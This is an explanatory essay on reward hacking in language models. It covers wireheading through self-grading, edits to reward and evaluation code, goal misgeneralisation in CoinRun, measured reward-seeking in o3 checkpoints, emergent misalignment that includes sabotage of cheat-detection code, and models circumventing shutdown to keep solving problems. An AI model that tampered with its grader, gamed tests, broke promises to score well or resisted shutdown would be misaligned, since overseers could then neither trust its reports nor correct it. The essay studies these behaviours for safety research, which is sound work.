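An agent in the envelope example could write its own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) let two small language models do the same. Wireheading means controlling the reward signal instead of doing the task.

They first proved that wireheading is the best policy when it is always available and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. Let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Then

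always wirehead: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

work honestly once, then wirehead: at most r + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r. If honest work earns a reward of 0.2, the agent gives up at least 0.8 with each honest step, however much weight it gives to the future.

Africa and Ting then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, an outside measure set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the self-grade condition, the model's grade was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

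On summarisation, the self-grading Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, where the same model received an outside reward, both were about 0.20. Accuracy here measured word overlap with a reference summary, and even a decent summary may score low on that measure, so 0.05 does not mean that one summary in twenty was right. It was still only a quarter of the accuracy in the control condition.

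Control over the reward explains less than half of the grade inflation on the summaries. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on average when they set the reward, but also by about 0.55 in the honest condition, where they had no effect on it. The 0.55 is ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward accounts for the remaining 0.37. Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. On arithmetic, Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 but still inflated its grades, so a model can learn a task and wirehead at the same time.

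The models did not need to understand any of this. Each training step made the model's recent answer and grade more likely if the grade was higher than usual. The reward no longer depended on the quality of the answer, so nothing in training kept the answers good.

### Which part of the output earns the reward?

Self-grading does not always end this way. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model graded its own answers against rubrics during training, and its grading improved as its answers got longer.

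The two systems differ in size and in their use of rubrics, but more basically, the Qwen model's training did not directly teach it how to grade, whereas Africa and Ting's updates rewarded the model for the grade as well as the answer. As a result, a Llama model that gave itself full marks became more likely to do so again. Yuan and colleagues' system was also safer in this respect, since its training pairs contained answers and no evaluations.

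Developers can therefore remove the most direct route to wireheading by leaving the grades out of the update. The grades may still drift, but no training step would reward the model for giving a high grade.

In a post about their paper, Africa and Ting write that they do not think wireheading is currently a large concern, because people usually filter self-evaluations before training on them. They expect it to matter more if models learn continuously without supervision. They also suspect that two models grading each other would inflate their grades if the tasks were hard enough. A model that understood its situation might inflate its grades even if it weren't rewarded for it, for example to influence whether developers release it.

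### Tampering by more capable models

Writing a number is the easiest way to tamper. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published a harder test, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery. They then gave it a task where it could edit the code that calculated its reward, and it did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

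The experiment showed that milder gaming can occasionally generalise to tampering. The low rate of tampering is a poor guide to current models, which are much better at finding and editing the code that scores them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reported that models from several developers exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models could say that users would not want this, and they rejected cheating when asked about it.

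*RewardHackingAgents* (2026) measured how often agents interfered with their evaluation during machine-learning tasks. Two agents worked on three tasks, with 40 attempts at each. When they could edit the evaluation code, they changed how it calculated or reported their score in half of the attempts. The researchers recorded no case of an agent trying to train on the test data. When they locked the evaluation code, no tampering succeeded.

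The jump from under 1% to 50% overstates the change, because Denison and colleagues counted only edits to the model's own training reward, whereas *RewardHackingAgents* counted any change, for any reason, to how a task's score was calculated or reported. Neither rate shows whether a model wanted a high score for its own sake or had just found the easiest way to complete the task as written. But the lock has the same effect whatever the motive, and it is an easy precaution when the scoring rule is a file. Locking is harder when the scoring rule is a judge that developers intend to keep retraining on the agent's work.

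### Do proofs about planners apply to trained networks?

The agent that Armstrong and colleagues describe knows how its actions affect its reward and maximises its total reward, but a trained language model may do neither. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward is better understood as something that shapes a network than as something the network tries to obtain.

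Suppose developers press a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever produced that behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later discover that it could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. Pressing it would also train the robot to press the button instead of tidying, so a robot that cares about tidying has a reason not to press it.

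Turner also rejects the appeal to theorems guaranteeing that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. These theorems generally require the agent to try every action many times, including disastrous ones, which no real system will do. Selecting for a result also does not always produce a desire for it. For example, evolution selected for the spread of genes, but people mostly want other things.

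Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a more worrying conclusion about agents that form theories of what their reward is for. A robot rewarded for a tidy room could theorize that tidy rooms are good, or that the reward signal itself is what counts. No observation can refute the second theory, and an agent that acts on it would try to take control of the signal.

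Turner's argument applies to methods that adjust a policy directly, including the usual ways of training language models, while Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that learns what produces reward and plans to get it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also did not analyse what happens when training starts with a language model. Such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and AI systems that pursue them, so one way reward-seeking might begin is that the model produces thoughts about reward and further training strengthens them.

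*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) notes that a model receives no reward once it has finished training. The paper argues that it still makes sense to treat the model as if it were maximising reward, provided that this predicts what the model does.

So far, the evidence on resistance to correction only loosely fits the planner's description. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, all from 2025, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely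 when the instructions explained how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Confusion about conflicting instructions is the better explanation for most of these results, because a model resisting to preserve its goal should not stop so easily.

Most language models are also not trained in the way the proofs assume. Suppose answer A scores 0.6 and leaves the judge unchanged. Answer B scores 0.5 but makes the next judge more lenient, so that later answers score 0.9 instead of 0.6. Over ten rounds, starting with B earns 0.5 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.6 points, and starting with A earns 6. A model planning over all ten rounds would choose B, but an ordinary training update compares the two scores in the current round and makes A more probable. The higher scores in later rounds reinforce the answers written in those rounds, not the earlier choice of B.

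Ordinary training therefore does not reward a model for how its answers change the future judge, which gives some protection against deliberate rigging. It does not protect against the kind of drift described in earlier sections, where the answer that scores best now also happens to make the judge more lenient later.

The protection could also fail. If a single training episode lasted long enough to include an update to the judge, the algorithm could credit B for the later scores. Developers could cause the same problem without noticing by running several training runs and keeping the one with the highest final score, because a run whose judge had become lenient would tend to score higher. A model that already had its own goals and understood how its answers would change it could also choose answers for their effect on its next version.

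Learning after release makes the last case more plausible. *Two notions of a goal* points out that once training ends, an agent can only pursue its goals, whereas an agent that keeps learning pursues them while feedback is still changing them. None of the language-model experiments above tested this directly. A test could offer a model a lower score now in exchange for a more lenient judge later, and measure how often it accepts.

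## Why can good scores in training hide the wrong goal?

A policy could learn the wrong goal even if a judge scored every answer correctly and no model could influence the judge, because very different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. A program generated varied levels, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a route, but it always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

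In the test, the coin was in a random place. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they ran to the right end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. Their skills carried over to the new levels without the intended goal, even though the training reward had been correct throughout.

Another game shows how agents can come to pursue a means as an end. The agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

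Sometimes the training reward does not determine what would count as a mistake. Agents that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the developers wanted the agents to seek lines or yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both goals.

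*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar failure in a language model. Researchers prompted DeepMind's Gopher with worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which the model had to ask the user for both values before answering. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it often asked a needless question. Gopher learned this from the prompt, without any reward training, so the problem is not limited to reinforcement learning.

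The coin problem was easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned the correct goal by continuing to train on levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward information from them.

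Other tasks need much more variety. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner, and they kept using the corner's location as a guide until the researchers had spread the cheese over a fairly large area. Someone also has to know which two goals to separate, which in CoinRun was obvious after the failure.

### Many goals, one training record

Langosco and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour:

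P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) · P(goal)

Suppose an observer initially thinks an agent's goal is three times as likely to be "reach the right-hand end" as "reach the coin". While the coin stays at the right-hand end, both goals lead to the same behavior, so the odds are still three to one after a million levels. Now suppose that in a level with the coin somewhere else, an agent trying to reach the right-hand end would run past the coin 90% of the time, and an agent trying to reach the coin would do so 5% of the time. A single run past the coin would then raise the odds to 54 to one in favor of the right-hand end.

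Training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. If two goals always produce the same scores, the reward cannot favour either of them, just as an observer cannot tell them apart. The result then depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn substitute goals that rely on simpler features than the intended goal, or that bring reward more often.

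Even two networks in the same training run can learn different substitutes for the intended goal. The CoinRun agents had one network that chose moves and another, called the critic, that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The first learned to move right, while the critic learned to value a location. Systems that train a policy and a judge together could develop a similar mismatch.

A language model could also learn the goal of doing whatever the grader rewards, which is much harder to rule out. The table shows three hypothetical CoinRun agents. The last column adds a faulty grader that rewards touching the wall but not getting the coin.

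| What the agent pursues | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | Coin elsewhere, faulty grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right-hand end | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The coin | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Whatever the grader pays for | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Moving the coin exposes the first agent but not the third, the reward-seeker, as long as it can tell what the grader rewards. Developers can build levels that place the coin away from the wall, but they cannot build a training task that rewards what they intend when the grader would reward something else, because the grader issues the reward. More variety in training therefore does not remove reward-seeking. Wherever the grader makes a mistake, training favours the reward-seeker over the agent with the intended goal.

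The faulty grader is a case of reward misspecification, and the third agent's goal is a case of misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two can occur together. In this example, the misspecification also makes the misgeneralisation more likely.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to score well with its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to make the two differ. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. They define a model's degree of reward-seeking as how much its behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

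The obvious test is to tell the model in the prompt that the grader rewards one thing and the user wants another. Capable models can recognise this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised it and submitted the code the user wanted.

The researchers therefore planted the beliefs through extra training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in a world where OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to one style of Python code and a second authority wants the opposite. The styles differed in trivial ways, such as using single or double quotation marks. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each authority wanted but not how AI models responded, because the copies might have imitated those responses.

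The second authority was necessary because, in early trials with only one, models guessed that everyone else agreed with that authority. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

The final measure compares how often the two copies use a style:

gap = logit(rate if the grader wants it and the other authority does not) − logit(rate if the preferences are swapped)

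Here logit(r) is log(r / (1 − r)), the logarithm of the odds. Using odds keeps the measure sensitive when a style is already very common or very rare. A positive gap means the model sided with the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader over users. They mostly blame that version's training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. If they are right, a change in the gap is better evidence than its size at any one time.

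### What happened during o3's training

In their main experiment, Højmark and colleagues measured such a change by applying the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They then tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

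On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between the other three authorities changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks and on tasks involving a promise, but mixed on tasks with an ethical dilemma and on more realistic programming exercises.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, these roles are swapped. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

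| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended more than the early one's on what it thought would score well. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early checkpoint did. A developer who tested only under that belief would have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

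The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw the documents, so the model did not learn to break promises from them. A second test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, showed a similar pattern.

Later checkpoints are more capable, so the rise may instead come from learning the documents better or remembering them more often while reasoning. The small change in the other gaps is some evidence against this, since better memory should affect beliefs about users too. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model whose choices did not depend on the preferences of users or EU law would show no gap between them, however well it remembered those preferences. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and several others separately and concluded that none adequately accounted for the rise.

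*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not reproduce the effect. This was one person's course project, so it cannot rule out an effect in larger runs, but it is a reason not to assume that every such run produces a reward-seeker.

The measurement also cannot show why a model follows its grader. A model might pursue approval as an end in itself, or as a way to keep developers from changing its other goals. Either model would break the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task. Once the grader had no more power over them, only the second model would lose its reason to please it.

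### How a trait spreads during training

Researchers need an account of how any trait becomes more common to explain why reward-seeking would grow. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes one that treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns. These are computations inside the model that influence what it does, often only in certain contexts, and training can increase or reduce their influence.

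Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this kind of reasoning into measurable quantities. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

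A much simpler calculation gives the basic idea. Let p be the share of a model's answers that show some trait. If training follows the slope of average reward, then

change in the trait's log-odds ∝ p(1 − p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

The bracket means that a trait spreads if answers that show it score better on average, even if the trait does not cause the higher scores. For example, if a model happens to think about the grader mostly in answers that score well for other reasons, training will still make such thoughts more common.

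The factor p(1 − p) means that rare traits spread slowly at first. For the same reward advantage, the update is about 25 times as large when half the answers show the trait as when 1% do. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's starting state affects later training, calls a similar effect in its own toy model "rich-get-richer". A trait that never appears cannot spread at all. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point about motivations, since the reward function can only evaluate those the model tries out.

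The Apollo framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose developers train a model with 1,000 updates. If they use all of them on one kind of task, a habit that helps only there can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If they spread the updates evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such habit can be reinforced only about ten times, but a strategy that helps everywhere can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times.

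Varied training is also the standard fix for the CoinRun failure, so the prediction suggests a trade-off. Moving the coin around weakens narrow substitutes such as running right, but the same variety strengthens whatever works everywhere. That could be something welcome, such as reading the question carefully or doing what the user wants, or it could be working out how the grader will mark the answer. Working out the marking has an advantage only where the grader's marks differ from what the developers intended, so the prediction is much more worrying for developers with poor graders.

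### What a moving reward adds

A dynamic reward could affect the policy's goals in two ways. No experiment described here compared the policy's goals under fixed and changing rewards, so what follows is mostly inference from results about other kinds of training.

A policy may keep habits that an earlier judge rewarded. For example, the first judge might reward flattery until 99% of the policy's answers contain it, before a better judge takes over. If training compares 16 answers to each prompt, all 16 will contain flattery about 85% of the time. In those cases, the new judge penalizes every answer equally for flattery, however large the penalty, so training gets no signal to reduce it. If the new judge neither rewards nor penalizes flattery, training won't push the policy to drop it in the other cases either.

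Wolf and colleagues found that over-trained policies did not recover under a better reward model, which supports part of this argument. Their experiment measured the quality of answers, so it shows a lasting effect on behaviour. It is untested whether earlier judges also leave lasting goals, which would show up in new kinds of situations.

Changing the judge during training may also favour the one strategy that works under every judge. In this invented example, three successive judges each reward good work but also have a quirk that can add 0.1 to a score. The first gives the extra for long answers, the second for confident ones and the third for lists.

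| Strategy | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always write long answers | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Do the task as intended | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Work out what the current judge likes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Writing long answers scores as well with the first judge as thinking about what that judge rewards, and it is simpler. A fixed reward can therefore teach a model a crude habit without teaching it to think about the judge. Changing the judge stops this habit from scoring well, which is one of the main reasons for doing it. But adapting to whatever the current judge rewards then scores highest, above doing the task as intended.

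This outcome depends on two conditions. First, the judges must have quirks worth exploiting. If they rewarded only good work, the second and third strategies would score equally well, and thinking about the judge would not raise the score. Second, the policy must be able to tell what the current judge rewards. If it cannot see the rubric and gets no other clue that the rubric has changed, it has to rely on whatever scores well on average, which may well be doing the task properly. But in self-rewarding training, the policy and the judge share the same parameters, so the policy may have unusually good information about what the judge rewards.

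The o3 experiment shows that sensitivity to the grader can grow during reinforcement learning, and the Apollo framework predicts that variety across tasks encourages it. Extending that prediction to a judge that changes over time is an analogy. Researchers could test whether it holds by training two copies of a model, one against a frozen judge and one against a changing judge, and applying Højmark and colleagues' method to both.

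### When learning to cheat spreads

A flawed reward can also teach a model things that have little to do with its grader. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit before any test could fail. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training environments where those cheats worked.

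Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to its coding scores. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about hiding its real aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. They use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread of misconduct from one narrow habit.

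Training had rewarded the model for cheating on tests but never for sabotage or helping malicious users, so reward-seeking alone doesn't explain that behavior well. A better explanation is that the model was trained on a great deal of human writing in which people who cheat also do other bad things, so rewarding the cheating made the other bad behavior more likely too. This would explain why the misconduct spread much less when the training prompts described the cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

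Training models to cheat can also make them more attentive to graders. Højmark and colleagues tested two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research had trained. On one coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15, so the size of the effect evidently depends a great deal on the model.

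Both results matter when developers correct a judge only after the policy has exploited it, because by then the policy may have learned more than the exploit. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but much of the misconduct continued when it worked as an agent. Training with a later judge could likewise correct only the behaviour that judge evaluates.

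### Does the reward become the goal?

Much of this evidence fits Turner's argument that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming something the network wants. The CoinRun agents were rewarded for getting coins but learned to run to the right, and the agents in the other game learned to hoard keys. None of them learned to value the reward itself, and the model that sabotaged code for no reward did not obviously do so either.

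*Reward is not the optimization target* also sets a demanding standard for evidence against its claim. To count as a "reward optimizer", a model must reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Most reward hacking doesn't meet this standard, since it may only be the easiest way to complete the task as written. Even the late o3 checkpoint's broken promises don't clearly qualify, because breaking the promise also finished the user's task.

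Some of Højmark and colleagues' other evidence comes closer. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A late o3 checkpoint explicitly set the request aside to get the reward. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, but in tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts.

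The same paper cites Anthropic's research on Claude Fable 5, which found internal signals that tracked how easy an environment was to exploit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So at least some of the model's success in training depended on representing the grader, whether or not its output mentioned the grader.

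These findings count against a strong reading of Turner's claim, in which language models would rarely come to pursue what their graders reward, but not against the mechanism. Training can strengthen a habit of working out what the grader will accept, as it can any other habit, and when this habit extends across many tasks, it is hard to tell apart from a goal. How common the habit becomes is an empirical question. It was strong in late o3 checkpoints on some tasks, but vigji did not find it growing in Olmo 3.

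Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take over. The concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than real help, and that they are learning to game the process that grades them.

There is good evidence that models are learning to game their grading. Besides the o3 results, Højmark and colleagues cite METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in that model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

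To get from there to a takeover, models would have to pursue reward, or goals they picked up while pursuing it, over long periods and outside the tasks that trained them. They would also need the ability to overcome the people and systems watching them. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results make the first condition more plausible, because they show misconduct spreading well beyond the behaviour that earned the reward. But the o3 checkpoints were choosing between a grader and a developer within a single coding task, and the experiment did not measure whether they would act against people to secure future reward.

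## Do language models form preferences, and what happens when they choose their own goals?

Training could give a model goals other than seeking reward. Researchers have looked for such goals by asking models to choose between outcomes when their choices aren't graded, and by giving models no task and observing what they do.

### Fitting a scale to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's choices were consistent enough to represent on a single numerical scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two events at a time, asked which it preferred, and accepted only "A" or "B". The model answered each question 20 times, ten times in each order, so a model that always picked the first option would be counted as indifferent.

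The 500 events make 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers asked about 8,965 of them, concentrating on pairs that looked hard to call, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Their formula is a relative of the Bradley-Terry model used in RLHF. Each event x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and

P(the model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If x is one point above y on average and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time. If both spreads are 0.5, it should choose x 92% of the time.

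The researchers then used the fitted utilities to predict choices they had held back. For GPT-4o, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Across 23 models, the utilities fit better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Circular preferences also became rarer, falling below 1% of all triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also valued a gamble at closer to the average value of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires.

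No developer would have chosen some of these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues compared GPT-4o's choices about different numbers of lives and calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models had similar utilities, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. If they are right, such preferences can arise before any training with rewards.

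### Do the preferences survive a different question?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, placed them after long software logs and relabelled the options. GPT-4o and its smaller version still gave much the same rankings, so surface wording does not explain the results.

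Changing which answers are allowed is a tougher test. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) revisits the comparisons between countries, with and without a neutral option. A ranking of countries appeared when models had to answer on a four-point scale without a neutral point. The paper warns that researchers could make a model appear to have almost any preferences by choosing a suitable format. Forcing a choice cannot by itself produce answers as orderly as GPT-4o's, but it can make a slight leaning look like a firm ranking of human lives.

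Models also give inconsistent answers when asked for amounts instead of choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a particular person would pay for various items. If the answers are $30 for a mug and $50 for a lamp, the person should want $20 to swap the lamp for the mug. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and the researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. The models were judging on someone else's behalf, so the results are only indirect evidence about their own preferences. But a model can rank outcomes consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another, which matters whenever it has to weigh risks.

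A model's stated preferences may also be a poor guide to its behavior. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' stated principles with their choices in detailed scenarios, and proposes a way to measure the gap. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did. Mazeika and colleagues mainly collected stated preferences, since their models never had to act on their answers.

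*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the most direct test of whether such preferences motivate anything. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the utility measurements on seven newer models and got an even better fit, correctly predicting 94.4% of held-back choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other named one it had ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the entries without knowing which version of the prompt had produced each one.

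| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, or ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause, or no stated cause | 40.5% |

The models wrote no better when winning would bring about outcomes they had said they preferred, even though they could write better when simply asked to try harder. Their work did get worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore the consequences altogether. The researchers had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so that training seems to have affected the models' effort, while the fitted preferences did not.

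By the definitions at the start, these models have preferences that hold across a fairly wide range of wordings, but there is little sign that those preferences act as goals. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that they do. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting still only states a preference. A stronger test would give an agent several practical ways to bring about an outcome it ranks highly and check whether it uses them without being asked.

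### When in training do values settle?

A dynamic reward can reshape a model's values only if training on rewards changes values at all. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models with three to eight billion parameters through fine-tuning on example answers and then training on preference pairs. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

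The example answers had a large, early effect. One Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, became 38 percentage points more likely to give neutral answers about immigration, mostly within the first tenth of that training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, became 15 points more likely to give supportive answers. These shifts matched the training data, where 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers typically use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, and any opinions the models pick up are unintended.

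Preference training on two standard datasets then caused what Bhatia and colleagues call minimal drift. That term understates some of their results. One training method, SimPO, raised support on climate-change questions by 27 points, though most shifts were smaller. The researchers plausibly attribute the limited drift to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually express similar values and differ in style, so they give the model little signal to change its values.

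To test this, the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When DPO training favoured the supportive answers, the Llama model's support on immigration rose by 53 points. When training favoured the opposing answers, the model moved only partway towards opposition. PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, hardly changed the model's stance in either case, which they attribute to the KL penalty. With a weaker penalty, the stance moved more.

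Self-rewarding training could combine the conditions that moved values most. The model judges its own answers, starting with the values it learned from the example answers. If those values influence its scores, the winning and losing answers will differ in values as well as in quality. DPO also moves a model furthest in a direction it already leans. Bhatia and colleagues did not train a model on its own scores, so this remains a prediction. They measured the opinions that models expressed in their answers, and those opinions may guide a model's actions no better than the preferences that Zhou and Ackerman tested.

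Developers can also use fine-tuning to change a model's preferences deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly decreased. At least in models of this size, unwanted preferences of this kind do not seem hard to change once developers have found them.

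### Agents that choose what to practise

Preferences matter more when a model uses them to decide what to do next. An autotelic agent sets its own goals and practises them. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) tested one built from a language model with 248 million parameters. The agent practised in Little-Zoo, a text world where goals range from picking up an object to growing a lion, which requires growing plants first. Of the 25,000 goals it was given, 80% were impossible because the necessary objects were missing, so an agent that chose at random would waste most of its practice.

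MAGELLAN chooses goals by learning progress, which measures how much the agent's chance of success has changed:

learning progress = | estimated chance of success now − estimated chance some time ago |

A part of the system trained on recent successes and failures supplies both estimates. These invented figures show how it would rank four goals.

| Goal | Chance before | Chance now | Learning progress |
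|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improving | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Being forgotten | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Apart from some random choices, the agent would practise the improving goal twice as often as the one it is forgetting, and not practise the other two. Because the estimates come from a language model, success at one goal also changes the estimates for goals with similar meanings. In 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90% success in every category of goal without experts grouping the goals beforehand.

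Learning progress measures whether an agent is improving at a task, but not whether the task is worth doing. This was harmless in Little-Zoo because the researchers had written the goals and a fixed rule determined whether the agent had achieved them. An agent that invented its own goals could make as much learning progress by practising deception as by growing plants. Gaven and colleagues advise against applying their results to open-ended learning in the real world because they used a small model in a controlled setting.

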